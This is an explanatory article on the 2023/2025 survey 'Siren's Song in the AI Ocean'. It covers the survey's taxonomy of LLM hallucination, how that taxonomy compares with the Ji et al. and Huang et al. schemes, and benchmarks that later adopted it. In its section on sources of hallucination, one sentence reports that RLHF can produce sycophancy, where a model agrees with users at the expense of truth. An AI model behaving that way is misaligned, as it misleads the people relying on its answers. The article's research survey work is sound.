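# The reception and influence of "Siren's Song in the AI Ocean", a survey of hallucination in language models

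## The survey and its three kinds of hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Developers first train it on a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The output tends to be fluent whether or not it is correct. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for plausible output that is unfaithful to a source, inconsistent or false, but they disagree about which of these faults the term should cover. An invented medical diagnosis surely counts, but a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document is a harder case.

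*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on hallucination in language models and proposed sorting hallucinations by what they conflict with: the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established knowledge of the world. Twelve of the fifteen authors did the work at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Eight listed the lab as their affiliation, and four were interns, including the first author, Yue Zhang, then a graduate student at Soochow University.

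The project began as a public reading list on the code-sharing site GitHub, *llm-hallucination-survey*, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates to 10 July 2023. The authors posted the survey on 3 September 2023 and a revision on 24 September, still marked as work in progress. They submitted it to the journal *Computational Linguistics* on 4 September 2024, and the journal received a revised text on 21 May 2025 and accepted it on 12 June. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared in volume 51, number 4 (December 2025), pages 1373 to 1418. The journal version adds benchmarks and experiments from 2024. An early copy of the reading list already has the three categories and orders the remedies by stage of training.

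### Why the authors wanted a new definition

Before LLMs, researchers mostly studied hallucination in systems built for one task, such as translation or summarisation. Each task came with a source text, and hallucination usually meant output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source, a definition Zhang and colleagues took from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval king supplies no source, so this definition is little help in deciding whether a wrong answer counts. Zhang and colleagues argued that the versatility of LLMs had already greatly broadened the word's meaning, and they proposed the three categories to describe this broader meaning.

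"Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" also names three difficulties that it presents as new. The first is the amount of training data. A team that builds a summarisation system can check its examples by hand, but developers train LLMs on trillions of tokens gathered automatically from the web (about two trillion for Meta's Llama 2), and nobody can remove every fabricated, outdated or biased statement from a collection of that size. The second is the models' versatility. People use one model for many tasks, in many languages and subjects, and often for free-form writing with no single correct answer to compare against. This makes testing hard, and a remedy has to work nearly everywhere. The third is that the errors are difficult to notice. The journal version cites work in medicine and law where even specialists struggled to pick out the false statements.

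"Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" acknowledges that earlier systems could already produce convincing falsehoods, though often only in fields such as translation and summarisation. The versatility of large language models is the strongest reason for a new taxonomy, because it removes the source text that the old definition depended on. The other two differences make hallucinations more frequent or harder to catch without changing what a hallucination is.

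### The three categories

Leyang Cui, one of the Tencent authors, restated the 2023 definitions in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the survey's title (Cui (2024), *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*). The definitions below use the wording of that summary, and the worked examples come from the journal version.

**Input-conflicting hallucination** is content that "deviates from the source input provided by users". The input includes both the instruction (summarise this) and the material (the text to summarise), and a response can conflict with either. When it conflicts with the instruction, the model has usually misunderstood what the user wanted. Conflict with the material is hallucination in the older sense. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a short passage that begins "My friend Hill and I love playing basketball together", and the model returns an otherwise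 acceptable summary about "Lucas and I". A reader can find the mistake by comparing the summary with the passage, without any outside knowledge.

In a second example, the authors gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs' mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention. The authors called this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, so they use "conflicting" loosely enough to include answers that add to the input without contradicting it.

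**Context-conflicting hallucination** is content that "conflicts with previously generated information" from the same model. In the survey's example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league. The response first describes the commissioner, Adam Silver, as concerned for fairness and players' health, then says that "Stern's words and actions" clash with that concern. Stern was the previous commissioner, and a reader can see from the response alone that it confuses the two men. "Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" associates such errors with long answers and long conversations, and suggests that models either fail to retain what came earlier or fail to identify the relevant part of it.

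**Fact-conflicting hallucination** is content that is "not faithful to established world knowledge". The 2025 journal version also includes content that such knowledge cannot verify. For example, a model asked to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. The response fits the question and does not contradict itself, so the checks that exposed the errors about Lucas and Stern would not expose this one. Readers have to know the correct answer or look it up to notice the error, and those who ask the question are unlikely to know it already.

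The three categories differ in what a reader checks the output against. For input-conflicting hallucinations, the reader uses the prompt, and for context-conflicting ones, the earlier part of the response, both of which the reader already has. For fact-conflicting hallucinations, the reader has to check the output against the world, or against whatever record of it they trust.

Zhang and colleagues set four other faults outside the definition and gave an example of each:

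- *Ambiguity*: a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is the capital of a European country.
- *Incompleteness*: a model announces four steps for changing a tyre and gives two.
- *Bias*: a model describes a typical elementary school teacher as a woman.
- *Under-informativeness*: a model says that it does not know the answer to a question it should be able to handle.

The survey contrasts the vague reply about the capital of France with "London is the capital of France", which is false and could leave the user with a mistaken belief, while the vague reply is merely useless. This distinguishes vagueness well from fact-conflicting hallucination, but less well from the input-conflicting kind, since a reply that leaves out the name of the capital, or half the instructions for the tyre, also departs from what the user asked for.

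"Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" defines three kinds of hallucination but concentrates on the fact-conflicting kind, as earlier research on LLMs had done. It gives two reasons for this focus. First, work on translation, summarisation and similar tasks had already studied the other two kinds at length, whereas factual errors posed a harder problem because there is no single authoritative source to check them against, and choosing a suitable one for a given question is difficult. Second, factual errors do more damage in practical use. The early reading list shows the imbalance, with eighteen papers under fact-conflicting hallucination, eleven under input-conflicting and four, headed "preliminary studies", under context-conflicting. These counts support the claim that input conflicts had been studied at length, but they hardly support it for context conflicts, which look more neglected than well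 studied.

### Benchmarks: producing facts and recognising them

The journal version tabulates fourteen benchmarks (standard test sets), all of which concern fact-conflicting hallucination. Zhang and colleagues grouped them by the ability they test. *Generation* benchmarks score the truth of text that a model writes, while *discrimination* benchmarks test whether it can tell a true statement from a false one. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, can be used either way. One question is what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. In the generation format, the model answers freely, and a judge compares its answer with reference statements, such as that the seeds pass through the digestive system. In the discrimination format, the model chooses among four options, including that watermelons grow in the stomach.

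Discrimination is much easier to score than free text, because the evaluator only counts correct choices. For FActScore, which tests generated biographies, the evaluator breaks each one into small claims and checks every claim against a knowledge source. "Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" warns that automatic scores for generated text do not fully match human judgments, and that nobody had established how well a model's ability to recognise falsehoods predicts its ability to avoid them. The survey's table of results gives some reason for doubt, since OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.9 per cent on HaluEval, a discrimination benchmark, but 38.8 on SimpleQA, where models must supply short factual answers. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the format, but it does show that a high score on HaluEval does not guarantee a good score on SimpleQA.

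### Sources of hallucination and the stages of training

The rest of the survey follows a model through four stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from the huge general collection and acquires most of what it can later state about the world. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train it on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer as an assistant would. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the LLM so that its responses get higher predicted scores. In *inference*, the finished model is used to answer users.

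"Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" traces hallucination to four sources, including missing or false knowledge from pre-training and overconfidence. A model may learn errors from its training text or treat two things that often appear together as factually related, and it does worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Models also often express more certainty than their accuracy warrants, and very large ones can be about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

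Fine-tuning can be the third source of hallucination. If the example responses contain facts that were not in the pre-training data, the model learns to answer confidently whether or not it has a basis for the answer. RLHF rewards responses that people prefer, so it can also lead to sycophancy, in which the model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. The last source is the way models generate text. They produce one token at a time and cannot take back an early mistake, and later sentences may elaborate on it to stay consistent, which researchers call snowballing. Models also commonly pick each token with some randomness, which makes the text more varied and, in several tests, less accurate.

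These sources can combine in a single answer. The wrong mother for Afonso II might come from a gap in pre-training, from fine-tuning that trained the model to always answer, or from both, and the output alone does not show which. The list of four sources can therefore guide an investigation, but it cannot be used to diagnose the cause of an error.

The survey covers remedies in the same order. The main one at pre-training is selecting better text. There is too much text to check by hand, so developers filter it with simple rules or, as Meta did for Llama 2, give extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia. SFT sets, which range from about a thousand examples to a few hundred thousand, are small enough for people to check. Zhang and colleagues inspected Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 machine-written examples, and found a considerable number of hallucinated answers. Developers can also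 add examples in which the correct response is "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because the people who write such examples know the limits of their own knowledge but can only guess at the model's.

"Siren's Song in the AI Ocean" describes RLHF as more promising, since the model can find the limits of its knowledge by trial. It gives the example of a reward scheme that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2023. A correct answer earns 1 point if the model states it plainly and 0.5 if it hedges; "I don't know" earns 0; a wrong answer loses 4 points if stated plainly and 2 if hedged. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, a plain answer earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, and a hedged one earns 0.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 2. Both are positive only when *p* is above 0.8, and there the plain answer always earns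 twice as much. A model that maximised this reward would therefore answer plainly when it had better than an 80 per cent chance of being right, decline otherwise, and never gain by hedging. The scheme penalises bluffing, but its effect depends on the exact numbers. The survey cautions that a badly designed reward can produce a model that refuses questions it could answer, a form of under-informativeness, which the survey distinguishes from hallucination.

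Most of the methods in the survey apply at inference, which takes fewer resources because it doesn't change the training. Some change how the model picks each token. Context-aware decoding, for instance, compares the model's predictions with and without a supplied document and favours the tokens that the document makes more likely. Others retrieve text from a search engine or database, either before the model answers or afterwards to correct a draft. A third group estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, or disagreement among repeated answers to the same question.

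The survey notes a weakness in each method. Commercial developers often withhold token probabilities, models overstate their confidence, and there is no settled way to measure agreement between differently worded answers. Retrieval supplies the reference source that a factual question lacks, but text from the open internet may be false or generated by another language model.

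## How its categories compare with those of Ji et al. and Huang et al.

Before Zhang and colleagues proposed their three categories, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, had divided hallucinations into two kinds, those that contradict the source and those that merely go beyond it. Zhang's team started from the older definition in that survey, which came out in a journal in 2023. At about the same time as Zhang's team, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei, revised the two-part scheme for language models. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which they first released in 2023, separates errors of fact from failures to follow the prompt or to stay consistent.

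### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Ji and colleagues took their two types from earlier work on summarisation and dialogue. An **intrinsic hallucination** contradicts the source. In their example, a news article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. An **extrinsic hallucination** is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary states that China has started such trials. The article does not mention China, so a reader with only the article cannot tell whether this is true.

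The source depends on the task. In summarisation it is a document, and in data-to-text generation it may be the table of scores from which a system writes a match report. In dialogue it is the conversation so far, sometimes with a few reference sentences. Researchers accept very little hallucination in a summary but somewhat more in casual conversation, where a chatbot should also be engaging.

Ji et al. also distinguish *faithfulness* from *factuality*, which some earlier papers had treated as synonyms by checking "factual" correctness against the source document. They treat faithfulness, which means staying true to the source, as the opposite of hallucination, while factuality means being true of the world. A true statement can therefore still count as a hallucination. They even count a private email address that a model memorised in training and then reproduces, because the address is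 real but appears nowhere in the input.

### Facts on one side, instructions and consistency on the other

Huang and colleagues kept both words but made each the name of a type of hallucination. A **factuality hallucination** conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, and it has two subtypes:

- *Factual contradiction*: the output conflicts with a known fact. A model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone (the wrong person) or of the light bulb (the wrong relation, since he improved existing designs).
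- *Factual fabrication*: established knowledge cannot verify the output. A model states that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". This subtype also takes in overclaims, such as the statement that the tower is widely recognised as having started the green architecture movement.

A **faithfulness hallucination** departs from what the user provided or from the rest of the output. It has three subtypes:

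- *Instruction inconsistency*: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?", and the model answers the question. Deliberate refusals of harmful requests do not count.
- *Context inconsistency*: a supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in mountain ranges.
- *Logical inconsistency*: a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

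Contradiction and fabrication can overlap. No Parisian tiger ever existed, so the claim about its extinction is false as well as unverifiable, and a strict reader could classify it as either.

### The same outputs under three schemes

The three schemes differ in the weight they give to two questions. One is which source the output should be checked against, which can be the prompt, the model's earlier output or the world. The other is whether the output contradicts that source or only lacks support in it. Ji et al. separate contradictions from unsupported claims, and the source varies with the task. Zhang et al. sort by source and group contradictions with unsupported claims. Huang et al. sort by source first, then separate contradictions from unsupported claims only when the output is checked against the world.

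The table shows which categories five outputs fall into. Some outputs match an example from the surveys. The entries for the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary changes a person's name | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context inconsistency) |
| A summary adds a true fact absent from the source | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting, judging by their Steve Jobs example | Faithfulness (context inconsistency), probably |
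| A response contradicts itself | Intrinsic | Context-conflicting | Faithfulness (logical inconsistency) |
| A model gives a false answer to a factual question, with no document supplied | Intrinsic if world knowledge is the source, otherwise unclear | Fact-conflicting | Factuality (factual contradiction) |
| A model makes a claim that neither the prompt nor world knowledge can verify | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting in the 2025 journal version, unclear in the 2023 preprint | Factuality (factual fabrication) |

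The three surveys differ only in what they call the error of changing a name. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system translates a Chinese sentence about Michael going to the bookstore on Thursday as saying that Jerry didn't go.

A true statement added to a summary is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues count it as extrinsic, although they allow that it may be useful and could even improve the summary. It should count as input-conflicting for Zhang and colleagues, since in the Steve Jobs example an answer counted as such because it was absent from the supplied paragraphs.

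Huang's example of context inconsistency, about the Nile, involves an outright contradiction, so it does not show whether an unsupported addition also counts. In their discussion of causes, Huang and colleagues describe a summary of a news item about a Dr. Kim to which the model adds "from South Korea", apparently because of the surname. They treat this as a hallucination, which suggests that an unsupported addition is enough. They also say that a model shows context inconsistency if it assumes a nurse is a woman when the supplied text gives no gender. Zhang's team classifies a very similar case, a schoolteacher described as a woman, as bias rather than hallucination.

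Huang et al. add to the ambiguity by describing Ji et al.'s category of extrinsic hallucination in two ways. In their introduction, they follow Ji et al. and describe it as output that cannot be verified from the source. A few pages later, they describe it as output that cannot be verified from the source "or external knowledge bases". The second description would exclude a true addition that anyone could find in an encyclopedia, although Ji et al. explicitly include such additions.

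The schemes also differ in the reverse case, where an article gets a date wrong and a model summarises it accurately. Under Ji et al.'s definition, the summary contains no hallucination because it is faithful to the article. Read literally, the other two schemes would count the date as a hallucination because it conflicts with the facts. Ji et al.'s definition seems better for judging a summarisation tool, which did what the user asked, but it leaves the error unmarked for a reader who takes the date as true.

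For the false answer, the disagreement is about whether there is a source to check it against. Ji and colleagues had already noted that research on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, although the old definition seems to provide none when a user supplies no text. In one of their examples, a system describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". They class the error as intrinsic because it contradicts Wikipedia, which describes the index as covering 30 prominent companies. The survey that Zhang's team cited for the old definition therefore contained a precedent for checking answers against world knowledge instead of supplied text.

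The precedent was loose, since Ji's team described the research as at an early stage, without a standard definition of hallucination, and had in mind systems that usually retrieved documents before answering. In a later section, they wrote that hallucination in large language models leans towards the extrinsic type. The same wrong answer about Afonso II's mother could thus be intrinsic, because it contradicts what historians know, or extrinsic, because the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues remove this uncertainty by giving factual errors their own category. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) later took a different approach in *HalluLens*, making the training data the reference source for extrinsic hallucination.

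The last row depends on what "unverifiable" means. Ji et al. call a claim unverifiable if the source does not confirm or refute it, even if a reader could easily check it elsewhere. Huang et al., and Zhang et al. in the journal version, call a claim unverifiable if established knowledge does not confirm or refute it. A statement about vaccine trials in China may therefore be unverifiable under Ji's definition but not under the other.

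### Two meanings of "context"

Zhang and colleagues' "context-conflicting hallucination" and Huang and colleagues' "context inconsistency" refer to different faults. Zhang's team uses "context" for what the model has already written, while Huang's uses it for material that the user supplies or a search system retrieves. The misplaced source of the Nile is therefore a context inconsistency for Huang's team and an input-conflicting hallucination for Zhang's. Anyone comparing rates of "context" errors across papers has to check which sense each paper uses.

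Zhang and colleagues do not keep to their own sense throughout. When they explain context-aware decoding, they write *x* for the user's query, *c* for the context and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> for the token that the model is about to produce. The method compares two probabilities:

*p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *c*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) and *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written, and the "context" *c* is the supplied document. Huang et al. also use "context" this way, but the taxonomy in "Siren's Song" depends on the word meaning the model's earlier output.

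The two schemes also place self-contradiction differently. Zhang's gives it a category of its own, while Huang's makes it a subtype of faithfulness hallucination with the label "logical", which fits some cases better than others. The faulty equation is an error of reasoning, but the response that begins with Adam Silver and ends with Stern simply mixes up two people. It fits Huang's broader description, a lack of self-consistency, better than the name of the subtype.

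Ji and colleagues discuss self-contradiction in their section on dialogue. They note that researchers had long called it "inconsistency" or "incoherence", while some had recently begun to use "hallucination" for conflicts with an external source. One of their examples is a chatbot that gives different answers to "What is your name?" and "May I ask your name?" They say such self-inconsistency can count as intrinsic, which makes sense if the source is the dialogue history, since that includes the chatbot's own replies. But the label "intrinsic" does not show whether the model has contradicted the user or itself. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction by giving self-contradiction a separate category, which is the clearest advantage of their scheme over the other two.

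### Task, stage and cause

The surveys also organise their material differently. After a general overview, Ji and colleagues go task by task through summarisation, dialogue, question answering, data-to-text generation, translation and work that combines images with text. For most tasks they give a definition, ways of measuring hallucination, remedies and open problems. This suits someone building a translation system but is awkward for a model that does all these tasks. Zhang and colleagues arrange remedies by the stage at which a developer can apply them. Huang and colleagues sort both causes and remedies under data, training and inference.

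Huang and colleagues describe Zhang's survey as "closely aligned with ours" but claim three differences: a unique and more layered taxonomy, a more comprehensive analysis of causes, and remedies tied directly to those causes. They were comparing their work with the 2023 preprint, in which Zhang and colleagues already listed four sources of hallucination and grouped remedies under four stages.

Huang et al.'s taxonomy is more layered, with two types, five subtypes and a further division of the factual ones. The claim that it is unique is harder to defend, because most of its categories have counterparts in Zhang et al. Zhang's team divide the user's input into instruction and material, and conflicts with these correspond to Huang's instruction and context inconsistency. Zhang's context conflict corresponds roughly to Huang's logical inconsistency, and fact conflict to factual contradiction.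 Huang's main addition was an explicit category for unverifiable claims, which Zhang's team included only in the journal version.

Huang and colleagues make more use of their taxonomy. They discuss methods for detecting factuality and faithfulness hallucinations separately, and they label seventeen benchmarks by which type each one tests. Nine test faithfulness, one of which also tests factuality, whereas every benchmark in Zhang's table concerns facts. The labels are not always convincing. Huang's table lists HaluEval as a test of faithfulness, while Zhang's lists it as a test of fact-conflicting hallucination. Huang's team also label SelfCheckGPT-Wikibio a faithfulness benchmark, although they describe it in the text as a set of machine-written Wikipedia articles that people annotated for factuality. If the designers of a taxonomy have trouble applying it to well-known benchmarks, other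 researchers will probably disagree about how to classify individual outputs.

The second claim is better supported. Huang and colleagues cover causes missing from Zhang's section on sources. One is the softmax bottleneck, a mathematical limit on the probability distributions a model's final layer can express. Another is the "reversal curse", where a model that can answer when a fact takes the form "A is B" may fail when asked to go from B to A. They also divide gaps in knowledge into rare facts, facts newer than the training data and facts in copyrighted text.

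Huang et al. list more causes but do not classify them more cleanly. They report under both "data" and "training" that fine-tuning on facts new to the model encourages hallucination. They place snowballing, in which an early mistake leads to later ones, among the effects of pre-training, while Zhang et al. attribute it to the way models generate text. The two surveys also define "over-confidence" differently. Zhang et al. use it for unwarranted certainty about an answer, and Huang et al. for excessive attention to the text generated so far at the expense of the source.

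Huang and colleagues differ from Zhang and colleagues in linking remedies to causes, and retrieval is the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues discuss it under inference, because that is when the system looks things up, while Huang and colleagues discuss it under data, because it supplies knowledge missing from the training data. Huang and colleagues also place a method that adjusts a model's internal activations during inference under training, because its purpose is to reduce sycophancy that RLHF may have caused.

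Zhang and colleagues also link remedies to causes. In the journal version, they divide fine-tuning remedies into those for hallucinations that began in pre-training and those for hallucinations that fine-tuning itself introduces, and they present Schulman's reward scheme as an answer to the second kind. Ji and colleagues had linked remedies to causes before Huang's team did. They separated causes in data from causes in training and inference, and grouped remedies in nearly the same way.

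Huang et al.'s arrangement of remedies by cause is better for explaining why a remedy should work, but it helps less in choosing one, because one can rarely tell from a wrong answer what caused it. A company that uses another firm's finished model can find nearly every remedy it could apply in Zhang et al.'s section on inference.

### Whether Ji et al. took up the new categories

Huang and colleagues also say that Ji's survey leaves out large language models. That was true of the original, but Ji and colleagues later added a section on them, dated January 2024. In it they broaden the definition of hallucination to include departures from world knowledge as well as from the source input, much as Zhang and colleagues had done in their preprint four months earlier.

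The new section cites the preprint twice, both times about training data. Ji and colleagues cite it when they recommend keeping unreliable or unverifiable text out of pre-training, and when they note that fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to check by hand. The passage that widens the definition does not cite it, and the three categories do not appear there. Ji's team used the survey for remedies but kept their own two types.

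## What later research took from the survey

Other researchers used the survey's three categories more than Ji's team did. Later papers use the survey to support the general claim that hallucination is a problem, to name the error they are studying, and to label data. The general citations don't depend on the survey's taxonomy. Labelling depends on it most, because annotators have to decide which category each output belongs to.

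Citation counts cannot separate these uses. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, cite the survey in their opening paragraph for the point that hallucinations undermine trust and can do harm, and later as the source of the labels they gave to 251 chatbot responses. An index would count their paper once, the same as a paper that cited the survey only for the opening point. The preprint and the journal article also have separate entries, and Zhang and colleagues posted a third version of the preprint on 14 September 2025, so a later citation of the preprint may refer to the 2023 text or to the revised one.

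### A name for factual errors

Several teams adopted the term "fact-conflicting hallucination" and left the survey's other two categories aside. In October 2023, a month after the survey's preprint, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *Unveiling the Siren's Song*, which echoed the survey's title and listed its three categories. They argued that people can spot input and context conflicts fairly easily, and built a benchmark, FactCHD, for factual errors alone. For the 2024 conference version, they removed the reference to the siren from the title but kept "fact-conflicting hallucination".

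FactCHD, which took the name of its task from the survey, tests whether a system can label a response to a question as factual or non-factual and explain why. About 64 per cent of the 6,960 test items depend on a plain factual statement. The rest require the system to chain several facts together, compare them, or combine sets of them. Chen and colleagues added these four patterns of factual error themselves. They had ChatGPT write the questions and responses from linked facts in databases such as Wikidata and from claims in older fact-checking collections, and a team of 21 people filtered the results. ChatGPT therefore wrote most of the errors on instruction, and they may differ from the errors it makes when it is trying to answer.

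Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, brought the name into software engineering. Drowzee is a tool for *metamorphic testing*, a way to check programs without a ready list of correct outputs. The tester relies on known relations between cases. For example, if horses are bigger than dogs and dogs are bigger than cats, then horses must be bigger than cats. Drowzee collects facts from sources such as Wikipedia, uses logical rules like this one to derive new facts, and turns the results into yes-or-no questions. For instance, it can work out whether Haruki Murakami and Bob Dylan have won the same prize by comparing the lists of prizes each has won. The model under test must give reasons for its answer, and Drowzee compares the structure of those reasons with the derived facts, so a correct "yes" can still fail if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

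Li and colleagues used Drowzee to test six models in nine domains and found hallucination rates between 24.7 and 59.8 per cent. Weak logical reasoning contributed most to the errors, and questions about time were especially hard. Because Drowzee generates questions to expose errors, these rates are not estimates of how often the models misled ordinary users.

The paper credits the three categories jointly to Zhang et al., Huang et al. and one other work, so the citation alone does not show which survey they came from. Huang et al. use a different scheme, and the definitions clearly follow Zhang et al., including the examples of a summary that changes a name and a response that switches between two people.

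In *OnionEval*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) credit the categories to Zhang et al. alone. They asked why small models, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, do nearly as well as large ones on some hallucination benchmarks and far worse on others. In their 3,356 questions, a model has to judge whether a statement is a hallucination, such as the claim that aliens invented the Segway. The same false statement then appears, along with the true one, inside a story about somebody reading a book, and then inside a longer story in which the reader is in a coffee shop. Llama 3.1 8B judged 98.49 per cent of the bare statements correctly, but only 0.15 per cent in the first story and 0.53 per cent in the second. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 91.46 per cent to 89.08 and 89.80.

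Some of that collapse may have little to do with factual errors, because Sun and colleagues also count a reply as an error if it does not address the question. In their example, a model asked about the statement "Toronto is the capital of Canada" replies that Canada is a country. The reply is true, and in Zhang et al.'s terms it is closer to an input conflict. A score of 0.15 per cent on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. The small model probably gave the same wrong verdict nearly every time or failed to give one, but the published accuracies do not show which.

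There is also a flaw in the paper's "context influence" score, which is meant to measure how much the surrounding story affects a model. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on bare statements, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> its accuracy in the two stories. The score is

(1 − *a*) + ½[(*a* − *b*<sub>1</sub>) + (*a* − *b*<sub>2</sub>)] = 1 − ½(*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)

The accuracy on bare statements cancels out, leaving the average error rate in the stories. Qwen2.5 7B, which judged only 50.48 per cent of bare statements correctly, scores about 0.98, and Llama 3.1 8B scores about 1.00. But the stories lowered Llama's accuracy by about 98 percentage points and Qwen's by about 48.

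FactCHD, Drowzee and OnionEval all report results for "fact-conflicting hallucination", but their percentages cannot be compared because they measure different abilities. FactCHD tests whether a system can judge and explain someone else's response, Drowzee tests a model's own answers and reasons, and OnionEval tests verdicts on single statements.

### Labelling real conversations

Ren and colleagues, at the University of Hamburg, made the fullest use of the taxonomy. Most benchmarks for detecting hallucinations contain errors that researchers prompted a model to make, or answers to questions that researchers had collected. Ren's team wanted errors from ordinary use, so they drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed unsafe ones and groups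 that mainly involved writing stories or code. They sorted the rest by topic and sampled 400 in proportion to each topic's size. The resulting benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 800 query-response pairs.

Annotators judged 251 of the 800 responses, or 31.4 per cent, to contain a hallucination, and assigned each of these to one category:

| Category | Responses | Share of hallucinated responses |
|---|---|---|
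| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

The counts support Zhang et al.'s decision to concentrate on factual errors. But input conflicts, which the benchmarks in the survey's table do not test for, made up a third of the hallucinations in everyday chat. The average query was 20 tokens long, too short to include a document, so most of the 85 input conflicts were probably failures to do what the user asked rather than misreadings of supplied text.

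The count of nine context conflicts is weaker evidence of how common they are, because the sample could hardly have contained many. The survey associates self-contradiction with long answers and long conversations, but these conversations had two exchanges and the average response was 134 tokens. Ren's team also left out stories, a kind of long text in which a model could easily contradict itself.

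The age of the chats also limits how well the other figures apply to newer models. The responses came from 25 models, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced nearly 46 per cent of them and GPT-4 only 1.25 per cent. The 31.4 per cent rate describes the chatbots of mid-2023, and the balance between the categories may have changed as models became better at following instructions.

Three annotators independently judged the first 200 conversations, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. On whether a response contained a hallucination, the three reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Ren and colleagues call this result "moderate" when they report it, but "high" in their section on limitations. They do not report agreement on the category, so it is unclear whether different people apply Zhang et al.'s definitions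 in the same way. The annotators also had to put each of the 251 hallucinations into one of the three categories, so the labels do not show that the scheme covers every case.

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), a review of 64 studies in which people evaluated hallucinations, found that definitions were inconsistent across the field and that studies often omitted agreement figures and annotation guidelines.

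Ren's team also had six open models assign the categories. Each prompt contained one hallucinated response, its query and short definitions of the three categories, and the model chose one category. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found; 100 is perfect. The last column weights the categories by size. The bottom row shows what a program would score if it answered "fact-conflicting" every time. That row is not from the paper but is calculated from the category counts.

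| Model | Input | Context | Fact | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.1 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.1 | 12.0 | 75.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 8.0 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.5 | 11.8 | 65.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 50.2 | 21.6 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Always "fact-conflicting" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 48.1 |

Ren and colleagues observe that most models did best on factual errors. However, only Gemma beat the constant answer in that category, and two of the six models did worse than the constant answer overall. The best majority vote among several models averaged 64.8, below Gemma alone.

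The scores for context conflicts mean very little. There were only nine cases, and the models were not given the earlier exchange, so they could not detect a second response that contradicted the first. When Ren's team supplied the whole conversation, Gemma's score rose from 0 to 13.1, but Qwen-3-32B's fell from 21.6 to 15.4. With so few cases, one or two changed answers could account for either shift.

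The low scores also don't show that the categories are unclear, because the models were of modest size and were given no examples. Stronger models might do much better. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how often people agree on the same task.

### How the categories changed in use

Ren's team publish one example of each category, and all three depart from the survey or expose an overlap in it. Their example of a context conflict is a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.20 together, the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat, and the user asks for the price of the bat. The model sets up the right equation, *x* + 0.20 + *x* = 1.20, but simplifies it wrongly. The annotators classified this as context-conflicting because the steps are inconsistent.

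The label is defensible because a later line does conflict with an earlier one. But the survey attributed such conflicts to models losing track of what they have written, and a model can make an arithmetic error from one line to the next without losing track of anything. The error fits Huang et al.'s "logical inconsistency" much better, and an annotator who looked only at the final price could reasonably call it a factual error.

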